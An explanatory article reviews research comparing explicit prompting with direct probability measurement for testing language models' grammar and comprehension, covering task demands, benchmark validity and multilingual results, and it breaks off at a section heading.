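# Eliciting capabilities from language models by explicit prompting

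## How a language model is tested by asking, and what a failure can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts well which word comes next in passages from websites, books and other sources. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Because a language model accepts any text as input, researchers who want to know whether it can do sums, follow a story or recognise a grammatical sentence usually describe the task in words, let the model write an answer and grade it. This method is called explicit prompting. The input text is the prompt, and a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers is a benchmark.

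The method is cheap and needs little technical skill, which explains much of its popularity, but its results are harder to interpret than they look. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that AI researchers mostly treat a benchmark result and a capability as the same thing. A capability is what a model can do under some reasonable way of asking, which can differ greatly from what a benchmark records it doing under one particular way.

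### From a prompt to an answer

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) illustrates a grammar test for an older type of neural network with the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". An English verb agrees with its subject, here "keys", so the sentence can continue with "are" but not with "is". The test is difficult because the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the missing verb, and a program that simply matched the verb to the most recent noun would choose "is".

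Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the raw scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z / T) over the whole vocabulary)

T is a setting called temperature, and at T = 1 the formula gives the model's unmodified distribution. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "are" then gets 0.30 and "is" gets 0.05, while the other 0.65 goes to words such as "were", "in", "that" and "had". To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. The answer is therefore one of a great many that the program could have produced. A lower temperature favours the most probable token, so "are" is six times as probable as "is" at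 T = 1 but thirty-six times as probable at T = 0.5. One can also compute the probability of any complete sentence without generating text, by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it.

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. It has no particular tendency to answer questions, and may follow a question with another question, since questions in its training data often come in lists. Developers turn it into a post-trained model by training it further to follow instructions. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested three OpenAI models from different stages of this process. The first, text-curie-001, was essentially a base model. text-davinci-002 had additional training on examples, and text-davinci-003 also had reinforcement learning, a method that makes highly rated answers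 more probable. Explicit prompting works best with post-trained models. A base model may give a wrong or useless reply only because it has no tendency to answer questions.

### One item, three ways to score it

To measure string probability, a researcher gives the model only the words "The keys to the cabinet", with no question, and reads the probabilities of "are" and "is" from its output layer. The item counts as correct if "are" has the higher probability. With the invented numbers, the model passes because "are" has a probability of 0.30 and "is" has 0.05. The same comparison works on a minimal pair, which is two full sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table".

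In a forced choice, the researcher asks a question and supplies the possible answers, for instance "Which word is more likely to come next, *is* or *are*?" The researcher can take the model's written choice as its answer or compare the probabilities of the two options at the place where the answer belongs. Random guessing scores 50 per cent on average. The order of the options can also affect the model's choice, so Hu and Levy presented such items in both orders and averaged the results. They also point out that a model that handled a question about the next word perfectly would produce the same probabilities as in the direct reading. In their experiments, however, the two measurements often differed.

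For a free-form answer, the researcher asks the model to complete the sentence and grades whatever it writes. This is closest to ordinary use, but it makes grading harder. If the invented distribution also held under the instruction, "are" would directly follow "cabinet" in about 30 of 100 draws. Several of the other draws would also be good completions. "Were missing" agrees with "keys" too. "Had rusted" is correct English but can't be used to judge agreement, because "had" has the same form in the singular and the plural. "In the hall are missing" just places the verb later. A scoring program that looks for "are" straight after "cabinet" would mark all of these wrong, while a person, or a second language model acting as judge, might accept some of them.

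So the same distribution passes the item outright when scored by string probability and about three times in ten under a strict free-form rule. Hu and Frank (2024) give the general reason in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Sampling can miss a distinction that the distribution contains because the right answer has a low absolute probability, whereas comparing the probabilities of set options detects it.

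Researchers often cannot choose freely among these methods. Measuring string probabilities requires access to the output layer, and Hu and Levy had to exclude ChatGPT and GPT-4 from their study because OpenAI's interface for chat models did not supply token probabilities. OpenAI restricted this access for one more model two days before a conference accepted their paper. When a company offers only a chat window, researchers can test the model only by asking it questions.

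### Competence, performance and the child who misreads the question

Linguists and psychologists use the terms "competence" and "performance" to distinguish an ability from a test result. Noam Chomsky introduced the terms in 1965, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". For readers who think only humans can have knowledge, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, offer definitions that avoid the word. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can succeed without competence by cheating,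 or fail despite it by panicking.

The linguist Roni Katzir, whose argument Hu and Levy discuss, doesn't accept that the distinction carries over to language models, because he holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. A person who stumbles over a long sentence can recover with more time, but extra time would not help a model, because it always computes its next-word distribution in full from its parameters and the preceding text. Hu and Levy answer that a model's string probabilities may contain relevant information that the model fails to use when prompted for it, and that errors sometimes disappear when the prompt includes worked examples or the model writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Katzir is right that nothing like tiredness comes between the parameters and the output, but the distinction still applies because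 the same parameters can give a wrong answer after one prompt and a right one after another.

A task demand is anything that makes a test harder but isn't part of the ability being tested. Hu and Frank use arithmetic to distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make a sum more difficult, while presenting the same sum as a word problem or a picture changes the task demands. Elicitation is the tester's choice of prompt, examples, reasoning time, tools and sampling settings to bring out a capability. Under-elicitation occurs when a model performs worse than it does when prompted or equipped better.

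Developmental psychologists met these problems long before anyone tested language models. Infants drop their toys with no apparent thought for gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Firestone reads this as knowledge that poor motor control had hidden. With older children, the obstacle is often the question itself. In the false-belief task, a character leaves an object in one place, somebody moves it while the character is away, and the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. Three-year-olds tend to give the object's real location. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* offers one explanation, which is that children of that age can represent other people's beliefs but do not expect beliefs to be a topic of conversation, so they misunderstand what the adult is asking. Consistent with this, children succeed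 at younger ages on versions of the task that leave out the question.

Small changes in wording and order also matter in these experiments. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes a dispute over a version with three possible locations, on which one team had reported that children did poorly. Children did well in a replication, and the researchers blamed the earlier failure on asking three yes-no questions in a row instead of one open question. Four-year-olds also did much better on easy questions about true beliefs when those came before the false-belief questions. The researchers suspected that a question with an obvious answer made the children look for a trick.

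A fluent reply does not prove that a child understood the question. *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001) recalls a 1980 experiment in which children who were asked nonsensical questions neither sought clarification nor showed uncertainty. A language model is in a similar position, since the sampling procedure produces text after any prompt, sensible or not.

### What a score is made of

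A simple formula shows how much of a test result may have nothing to do with ability:

score = k·e + (1 − k)·g

The letter k stands for the share of items that the model can do. Of those items, e is the share on which it expresses the answer in a form that earns credit, and g is the rate at which it gets lucky credit on the items it cannot do. On a multiple-choice test with four options, pure guessing makes g equal to 0.25. (The formula is a simplification. It treats "can do" as all or nothing, and it gives zero for every answer the model could have found but failed to express.)

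Suppose a model can answer 80 per cent of the items (k = 0.8) and gives 70 per cent of those answers in a form that earns credit (e = 0.7). It scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 on those items and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 by guessing on the rest, for a total of 0.61. If a clearer instruction about the answer format raises e to 0.95, the total becomes 0.76 + 0.05 = 0.81, a rise of 20 percentage points with no change in ability.

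Inferring ability from a score is harder, because one equation has three unknowns. A model with k = 0.48 that never loses a mark on form also scores 0.61. If g is known to be 0.25 and e is unknown, a score of 0.61 fits any value of k from 0.48 to 1. Scores can also rank models in the wrong order. A second model that can do only 70 per cent of the items, but expresses 95 per cent of those properly, scores 0.74, which is higher than the more capable model's 0.61.

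### Why a pass and a fail are unequal evidence

To say that a model has a capability is to claim that some reasonable way of asking works. One clean success establishes this for the item tested, but a failure rules out only the way of asking that the researcher tried. In the formula, a low e is the usual suspected cause of a failure, and a high g is the suspected cause of a success. The term g covers leaked answers and unintended hints as well as luck. If these push g to 0.6, a model could score 0.61 with k as low as 0.025, meaning that it can do almost nothing on the test.

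The agreement test by Linzen and colleagues contained such a hint. They trained a second network on only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, which gave it very little information about sentence structure. It still chose the wrong verb form in only 4.2 per cent of cases, because most subjects stand close to their verbs. On sentences like the one about the keys, where the last noun before the verb differs in number from the subject, its error rate rose to 46.4 per cent. The full network's error rate was 0.83 per cent overall and at most 6.5 per cent on the sentences with a misleading noun. Both networks did very well overall, and only the harder sentences distinguished a grasp of structure from a shortcut. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* mentions a similar shortcut in an image classifier, which sorted photographs of skin tumours partly by whether a ruler was in the picture, since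 photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one.

Contamination is the other major source of undeserved credit. If the test questions or their answers were in the training data, a model can reproduce what it has memorised. Kearns lists contamination along with two other problems. Answer keys can be wrong, which can penalise correct answers, and paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change scores drastically.

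The two kinds of error call for different checks. After a suspicious success, the tester should try new items and items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. After a failure, the tester should change the format, explain the task better or measure in another way, and see whether the failure persists. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the competence–performance distinction to language models almost entirely to explain away successes. The complaint is fair, but not every failure hides an ability. Firestone recalls the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. His trainers suspected that apes fail at speech merely because they have the wrong vocal tract, so they taught him sign language instead. He picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, and this failure was more informative because his vocal tract could not explain it.

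### Whether a test measures what its name promises

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The "construct" is an abstract quality, such as intelligence or reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into parts to show where validity can fail. For example, GSM8K, a well-known collection of school mathematics problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems briefly, and an answer is scored as correct only if it exactly matches the right one. At each step from construct to task to score, the test can end up measuring something else as well, such as reading comprehension or skill at calculation.

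The team started from 46,114 papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts coded the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions concerned a contested notion. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In 21.1 per cent, at least some items required output in a strict data format such as JSON, which can cause a model to fail an item it could otherwise answer correctly. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries, which in the formula means estimating e instead of assuming it is 1. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper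 agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

That review judged benchmarks by what their makers had written about them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models in much the same order. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, the team tested whether a shared concept or a shared answer format better predicted similar rankings. Both helped, but the coefficient for format (0.275) was about twice that for concept (0.138).

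They also found that model rankings on BBQ, a bias test, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests, so BBQ seems to track something other than bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct option is "not answerable". A model that answers "John" loses the same mark whether it has absorbed a stereotype or reasoned poorly about what the sentence leaves open.

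## Grammar: asking a model versus measuring its probabilities

Grammar is useful for checking what a question measures, because researchers can compare a model's answer about a sentence with the probability it assigns to that sentence. Linguists traditionally study human grammar by asking native speakers which sentences are acceptable, and their judgments are fairly stable. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, applied this method to language models. They reasoned that a model with a human-like command of English should recognise when a sentence breaks a rule and give the same judgment every time.

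### Eighty sentences and a bias towards "yes"

The test had 80 English sentences, ten for each of eight grammatical phenomena, and half of them were ungrammatical. One phenomenon was number agreement, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Others were less familiar, such as centre embedding, where a clause sits inside a second clause, which sits inside a third. "The cake that the guest who the host had invited brought fell" (an invented example) is hard to follow but grammatical. Removing "brought" makes it ungrammatical because the guest's clause then has no verb, but readers easily overlook the gap.

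Dentella and colleagues gave each sentence ten times to three OpenAI models (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT). Each prompt began "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Of the 2,400 answers, 57.2 per cent were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. No model did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and 74.7 per cent of all answers were "yes". Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences did about as well as the models on the grammatical ones and far better on the ungrammatical ones.

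Those two percentages are enough to work out how well the models told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Let a and b be the rates at which the models accepted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Since the two kinds were equally common, the share of "yes" answers is (a + b) ÷ 2 and the accuracy is (a + 1 − b) ÷ 2. Solving for both gives a = 0.819 and b = 0.675. A model can be biased towards "yes" and still accept grammatical sentences much more often than ungrammatical ones, but these models accepted them only about 14 percentage points more often.

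The models also answered inconsistently. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the more frequent one, while people were more consistent and became steadier with repetition. Some of the inconsistency comes from the default settings, which Dentella and colleagues left unchanged and under which the program draws each answer at random from its probabilities. They argue that randomness should change only the phrasing of an answer and never turn a "yes" into a "no". The inconsistency does not explain the errors, however. When they kept only the more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" rose to 85.0 per cent and the models still failed on the ungrammatical sentences.

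The researchers expected critics to object that the models had misunderstood the task, and they gave two replies. The first was that chatbots usually display a warning when they cannot carry out a request, and no warnings appeared. This is weak evidence, since a model produces text after any prompt. The second, stronger reply was that if critics can excuse every failure as a misunderstanding, no experiment could ever count against the claim that models have human-like language abilities. Answering this requires a separate measurement of the same knowledge that does not involve asking the model a question.

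### Six models, measured and asked

Hu and Levy published such measurements in the same month. They tested three OpenAI models (text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) and three models from Google's open Flan-T5 family, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared reading probabilities directly with three styles of prompt on each of four tasks.

The four tasks are progressively less like what a language model does in training. In the simplest, the model predicts the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" at the end of a sentence about butterflies. The researchers added 222 news items from March 2023 to this task, which the models had almost certainly not seen. In the next task, the model chooses between two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The last two tasks test grammar with 735 minimal pairs, such as "Every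 child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one, the prompt contains a single sentence and asks whether it is good English. In the other, the prompt contains both sentences and asks which is better.

The simplest prompt puts a short question before the sentence. Another gives an instruction and addresses the model as "a helpful writing assistant". The wordiest presents the sentence first, then asks about it and ends with "Answer:", so the sentence is furthest from where the answer goes. In every condition, Hu and Levy compared the probabilities the model assigned to possible replies, such as "Yes" and "No", instead of having it generate a reply, so no model could lose marks for bad formatting.

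Reading probabilities directly nearly always gave the best result. The few exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best after the instruction, and the two davinci models, which did relatively well at choosing between words after the wordiest prompt. Models that scored above chance on the grammar questions did better with both sentences in the prompt than with one. Prompted and direct results also matched less closely as the task and the prompt moved further from next-word prediction.

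Hu and Levy concluded that failing such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammar. They also proposed defining a model's competence as the information in its string probabilities, and its performance as what it does when prompted. They did not try prompts with worked examples, which might have narrowed the gap.

### The eighty sentences rebuilt as pairs

Hu and Levy had used other sentences, so their results did not show what the models had learned about the grammar of the original 80 sentences. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) wrote a matching sentence for each of the 80, with the same words except for the feature under test. They then measured the probability of each sentence under text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two of the models that had done badly when asked. For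 seven of the eight phenomena, both models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs.

The exception was centre embedding, on which the human participants scored only 47.1 per cent. It may pose an additional difficulty for models, because the grammatical sentence in each pair contains one more verb, and every extra word lowers a sentence's probability.

The probabilities also correlated with human judgments of individual sentences. Hu and colleagues used surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, which is higher for less probable sentences. The higher a sentence's surprisal compared with its partner's, the fewer people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003.

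Some of the human "errors" were disagreements with the answer key. For example, 43 per cent of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as ungrammatical. On sentences that used "themselves" for one person, participants split into a group that agreed with the key and a group that accepted everything. Dentella and colleagues attributed human deviations partly to tiredness or slips of the finger, and partly to ordinary variation between speakers. The split suggests that variation matters more than they allowed. A model could therefore lose marks for accepting sentences that many English speakers accept.

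Finally, Hu and colleagues gave the models the exact text that people had seen in the original experiment, including the instruction to respond with C for correct or N for incorrect. In that experiment, the models had instead answered freely, and the researchers had classified the replies. With the new prompt, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. The two davinci models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the original study had not included, did better than the humans when scored with the original answer key.

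Wording therefore explains less than it first appears to. The new wording removed text-davinci-003's bias, but its answers were still inaccurate, even though its probabilities distinguished the paired sentences very well. For the newer models, a plain question with fixed answers was enough, without measuring probabilities. Some of their success could be due to contamination, since Dentella and colleagues had posted the full list of sentences online.

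### One cut-off for every sentence

In *Reply to Hu et al*, published in the same journal, the original team (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) object mainly that the reanalysis held models and people to different standards. People had judged one sentence at a time, while the probability method only requires a model to assign a higher probability to one sentence of a pair. Less than half of the material in the new test came from the original. The reanalysis also compared human judgments with model probabilities, although Hu and Levy had warned that a model's judgments and its probabilities are different things.

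Leivada and colleagues then tested the objection. They argue that a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, so if surprisal measures grammaticality, there should be a cut-off with ungrammatical sentences above it and grammatical ones below. They searched the data from the reanalysis for the cut-off that classified the most sentences correctly. The best one was right for only 60 per cent of sentences with text-davinci-002 and 58 per cent with text-davinci-003. The same models had scored 59 and 56 per cent when asked. Using probabilities to judge single sentences was therefore hardly any better than asking the models, and the near-perfect results depended entirely on comparing each sentence with its partner.

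They also found odd coding decisions. For example, when one model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" instead of giving a single letter, the reanalysis counted the reply as a correct C. The complaint is justified, but it does not explain the newer models' large lead over the davinci models.

The cut-off result is more serious, but there is a simple reason to expect it. Long sentences are improbable however well formed they are, and rare words and unusual subjects also make a sentence less probable. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked this idea into a theory. They imagine a speaker who has a message m and either puts it into words according to the rules (g = 1) or makes a slip (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then

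P(s) = the sum, over all m and g, of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Suppose that slips are rare, with a small probability ε, and that they occur about equally often whatever the message. Suppose also that an ungrammatical string usually comes from a slip in the nearest grammatical one. For a minimal pair with the message m, the formula then reduces to

log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

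where A is roughly constant and reflects how many different slips were possible. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message, and what remains is the cost of the slip. This is why a comparison within a pair can measure grammar. Between unrelated sentences the messages do not cancel, and they may differ by far more than the slip costs.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a grammatical error makes any string a thousand times less probable, and the message about a child is much more common than the one about a cellist.

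| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Every child has studied | 10⁻⁸ |
| Every child have studied | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Every cellist has sneezed | 10⁻¹³ |
| Every cellist have sneezed | 10⁻¹⁶ |

In both pairs, the grammatical sentence is a thousand times more probable than the ungrammatical one, yet no cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly, because the ungrammatical sentence about the child is more probable than the grammatical one about the cellist. Hu and colleagues give a real example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. Badly matched pairs have the same flaw. If a model assigned a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", that could simply be because "he" is much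 more common than "Cordelia".

The researchers tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The two sentences in a pair tended to be probable or improbable together, and this link weakened as their meanings diverged. If probability depended on grammar alone, all ungrammatical sentences would have probabilities near zero, whatever the probability of their grammatical partners. Differences in probability within pairs also matched differences in human acceptability ratings. The theory implies that this match should also weaken for pairs whose meanings differ more, and it did in English but not clearly in Chinese.

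For the cut-off problem, they pooled the English sentences and calculated how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Neither GPT-2 nor the much larger Llama-3-70B exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. On pairs, both models were right about 80 per cent of the time.

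We should therefore expect poor separation whether or not a model knows the grammar, so the figures of 60 and 58 per cent are only weak evidence that it doesn't. The theory came after those figures, so it explains them but did not predict them, and the correlations within pairs are better evidence for it. Noam Chomsky had predicted poor separation in 1957, when he wrote that ranking sequences by statistical likelihood would scatter grammatical and ungrammatical ones throughout the list.

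Leivada and her co-authors have also argued that the need for a partner sentence is itself a difference from people, who can judge a sentence alone, and this part of their objection still holds. Hu and colleagues respond that a fair test must suit the system under test, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube. That is a good defence of using pairs to find out what a model has learned, but a weaker defence of the phrase "human-like", because the human participants judged sentences one at a time. The best evidence that a model can also judge single sentences comes from asking GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to do so.

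### Why a question costs weaker models more

The davinci models failed a question that GPT-4 could answer, which suggests that the obstacle shrinks as models improve. Hu and Frank tested this on 13 openly available base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To say which of two sentences is more grammatical, a model must process the question, apply what it has learned to both sentences and express the result as "1" or "2". Measuring the probabilities it assigns to the sentences requires none of these steps. The steps should reduce performance more in models with limited capacity, much as young children do worse when an experiment requires memory or self-control as well as understanding.

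Across all the models, the advantage of direct measurement shrank as size increased. The statistical evidence was strong for word prediction (p = 0.005) and borderline for grammar (p = 0.046). Models in the Pythia and OLMo families stayed near 50 per cent on the grammar question at every size tested, so the gap could not close. Hu and Frank also followed one OLMo model through ten stages of its training. Its directly measured word prediction levelled off early, while its answers to questions about the next word kept improving for much longer.

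They found a similar pattern when they compared choosing an answer with writing one. On puzzles about patterns of digits, smaller models' performance dropped more than larger models' when they had to write the answer instead of choosing it. On trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the effect was not statistically significant.

These results fit the idea of task demands, but they don't show which of the extra steps causes the difficulty. Hu and Frank also call their notion of a task demand informal. All 13 models were base models with no training in answering questions, so the gap may be larger than it would be in a chatbot of the same size.

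Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, base and post-trained, with up to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 minimal pairs, and compared asking the models about grammar, with eight phrasings of the question, with measuring their probabilities. Accuracy was high by both methods, but measuring probabilities was more accurate for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, while asking was more accurate for those with 70 billion or more.

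The two methods seldom made errors on the same items. If each were right on 90 per cent of items and their errors were unrelated, they would still agree on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for such chance agreement, was about 0.25, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

To test whether a model has any special access to its own probabilities, the team compared it with nearly identical models. They used several copies of OLMo models whose developers had trained them in the same way from different random starting values. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match another copy's. A model's answers did predict the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical copy.

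Song and colleagues repeated the test with word prediction, including nonsense sentences and random strings of words. These have no right answer, so the two methods could not match merely because both were correct. The result was the same. The researchers acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently.

The low agreement, and the better answers of the largest models, are consistent with the idea that answering a question about a sentence draws partly on information in the model's parameters other than what determines the sentence's probability. If so, a prompted answer can be better or worse than the probabilities. Hu and Levy's proposal can be read as implying that the answer only imperfectly reports knowledge held in the probabilities, in which case it could only be worse.

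### Asking about meaning instead of grammar

The original team had meanwhile tried to avoid the problem by dropping questions about grammar. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) asked seven models simple comprehension questions, reasoning that chatbots are meant to answer questions about a text. One item gave the text "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. The models were asked each question three times and, as a group, were correct about as often as if they had guessed, though individual models differed greatly. GPT-4 reached 83 per cent, and Llama 2 and Falcon reached 66 per cent. Most models did worse when free to answer at length than when restricted to one word. The 400 human participants answered about 90 per cent correctly.

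Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, including Hu and Mahowald, then re-examined the test in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025). They suspected that people had done so well because they could look back at the text, so they gave the items to 120 new participants. Those who saw the text and question together scored 85.2 per cent, and those who could not return to the text scored 73.0 per cent. With one-word answers, GPT-4 scored 81 per cent and OpenAI's later model o1 answered everything correctly.

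Whether people beat GPT-4 thus depends on whether they can reread the text. Goldberg and colleagues regard the version without rereading as the more natural test of comprehension. But a model has the whole text in its prompt while it computes the answer, so people who can reread are the closer comparison, and they scored slightly higher than GPT-4. The perfect score of o1 is the same in either comparison.

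Other findings in the re-examination are harder to dispute. Llama 2 scored 66 per cent when asked, but it gave the expected answer a higher probability than the alternative on every item. Two coders judged that the original study had graded 25 per cent of the longer answers too harshly or wrongly. Forty per cent of the items asked about hugging, kissing or greeting, which people usually do to each other. If Mary kissed Alice and the question is whether Mary was kissed, the expected answer is "no", but a reader who assumes that Alice kissed her back has still understood the text. Both people and the weakest models made more errors on these items.

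The team also showed that "Is this grammatical?" can mean either whether linguists class a sentence as grammatical or whether it sounds acceptable to ordinary speakers. Linguists class "Dogs dogs dog dogs" as grammatical, because "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow, but the participants gave it an average of 2.08 on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, gave a new sentence of the same type a 2 when it received the same instructions as the participants, and a 7 when asked for the rating that professional linguists would give. The 2 would be wrong under an answer key based on linguists' analyses, although it matches what most English speakers think.

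### A hundred and one languages and a reversal

Nearly all of this evidence concerns English. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared asking and measuring on 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages. They tested six families of open models, in base and post-trained versions. All the pairs concern agreement, mostly between subject and verb. They measured by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. They asked by showing the model both sentences, with the question of which was grammatically correct in that language and an instruction to respond only with 1 or 2. Guessing gives 50 per cent by either method.

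The scores for the largest model in each family, in per cent and with every language counting equally, are as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Base, measured | Base, asked | Post-trained, measured | Post-trained, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyAya | 3.35 billion | 76.7 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 80.9 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
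| Qwen 3 | 30 billion | 80.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35 billion | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Average | | 81.9 | 70.1 | 78.3 | 69.6 |

On average, the post-trained models scored 78.3 per cent by probability and 69.6 per cent when asked, as the earlier English studies suggested they would. But the models varied widely. The two smallest scored about as well as the rest by probability but could barely answer the question, as Hu and Frank's account implies. Qwen 3.5 scored only two points lower when asked. Google's Gemma 4 scored higher when asked, at 82.3 per cent compared with 76.1 per cent by probability. Chen and Jumelet put the sampling error of each average at no more than half a point, so chance cannot explain a difference of this size.

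In the base version of Gemma 4, measuring probabilities scored slightly higher than asking. Post-training put asking ahead because it lowered the measured score by 9.5 points and the score on the question by only 2. In the direct measurement, 14.5 per cent of the pairs went from right to wrong and 2.9 per cent went from wrong to right. The newly wrong pairs included an easy English one in which "many details" should go with "remain" and not with "remains".

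Gemma 4 still answers most questions about agreement correctly, so it may not have forgotten this rule. Part of the loss may come from the measurement. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on the bare sentence, but placed the sentence inside the chat format for post-trained models. A model trained to produce helpful replies may assign a low probability to an isolated sentence about unfinished details there. When the researchers introduced the pair with a line in the language under test, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German"), the average score of the post-trained models rose from 78.3 to 80.6 per cent. The gain was largest for languages with little text on the web. Measuring probabilities therefore also requires elicitation, and a bare sentence is only one way to do it.

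The comparison is less informative for rare languages. By direct measurement, the post-trained models averaged only 62.5 per cent for the 36 languages with the least web text, against 94.5 per cent for the seven with the most. If a model scores close to chance by direct measurement, there is little measured knowledge that a question could fail to elicit. A small gap between the methods in such a language therefore does not show that the model answers questions about it well.

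The result for Gemma 4 refutes the claim that prompting always under-reports what a model knows about grammar. In 2025, Hu and colleagues still described asking as a method that systematically underestimates grammatical competence. That was true of the davinci models and is still true of Llama 3 and TinyAya, but it depends on the model. The result also counts against equating competence with string probabilities. Gemma 4's answers about agreement are right six points more often than its probabilities are, which could not happen if the probabilities contained everything the model had learned about agreement.

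Hu and Levy's more careful conclusion, that failing when asked does not prove a model lacks the knowledge, still holds, and the same is now true of a poor score by direct measurement. Where both methods are available, the higher score is the better guide to capability, provided the difference exceeds the sampling error. Researchers cannot compare the two for chat-only models, but the table suggests that they may lose little by only asking recent ones. Chen and Jumelet also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that several of the tested models can do before answering, so the scores for asking may be too low.

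## Syntax trees and invented languages: asking for a linguist's analysis

A model may correctly answer "yes" to a question about a sentence only because it is biased towards "yes". A linguist's analysis, such as a diagram of a sentence's structure or the rule behind a list of word forms, is much harder to get right by accident. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, asked language models for such analyses. The 2025 version of their paper compares GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's first model to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers call the skill of producing formal analyses "metalinguistic ability", to distinguish it from the skill of using a language.

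### Four tasks and 480 answers

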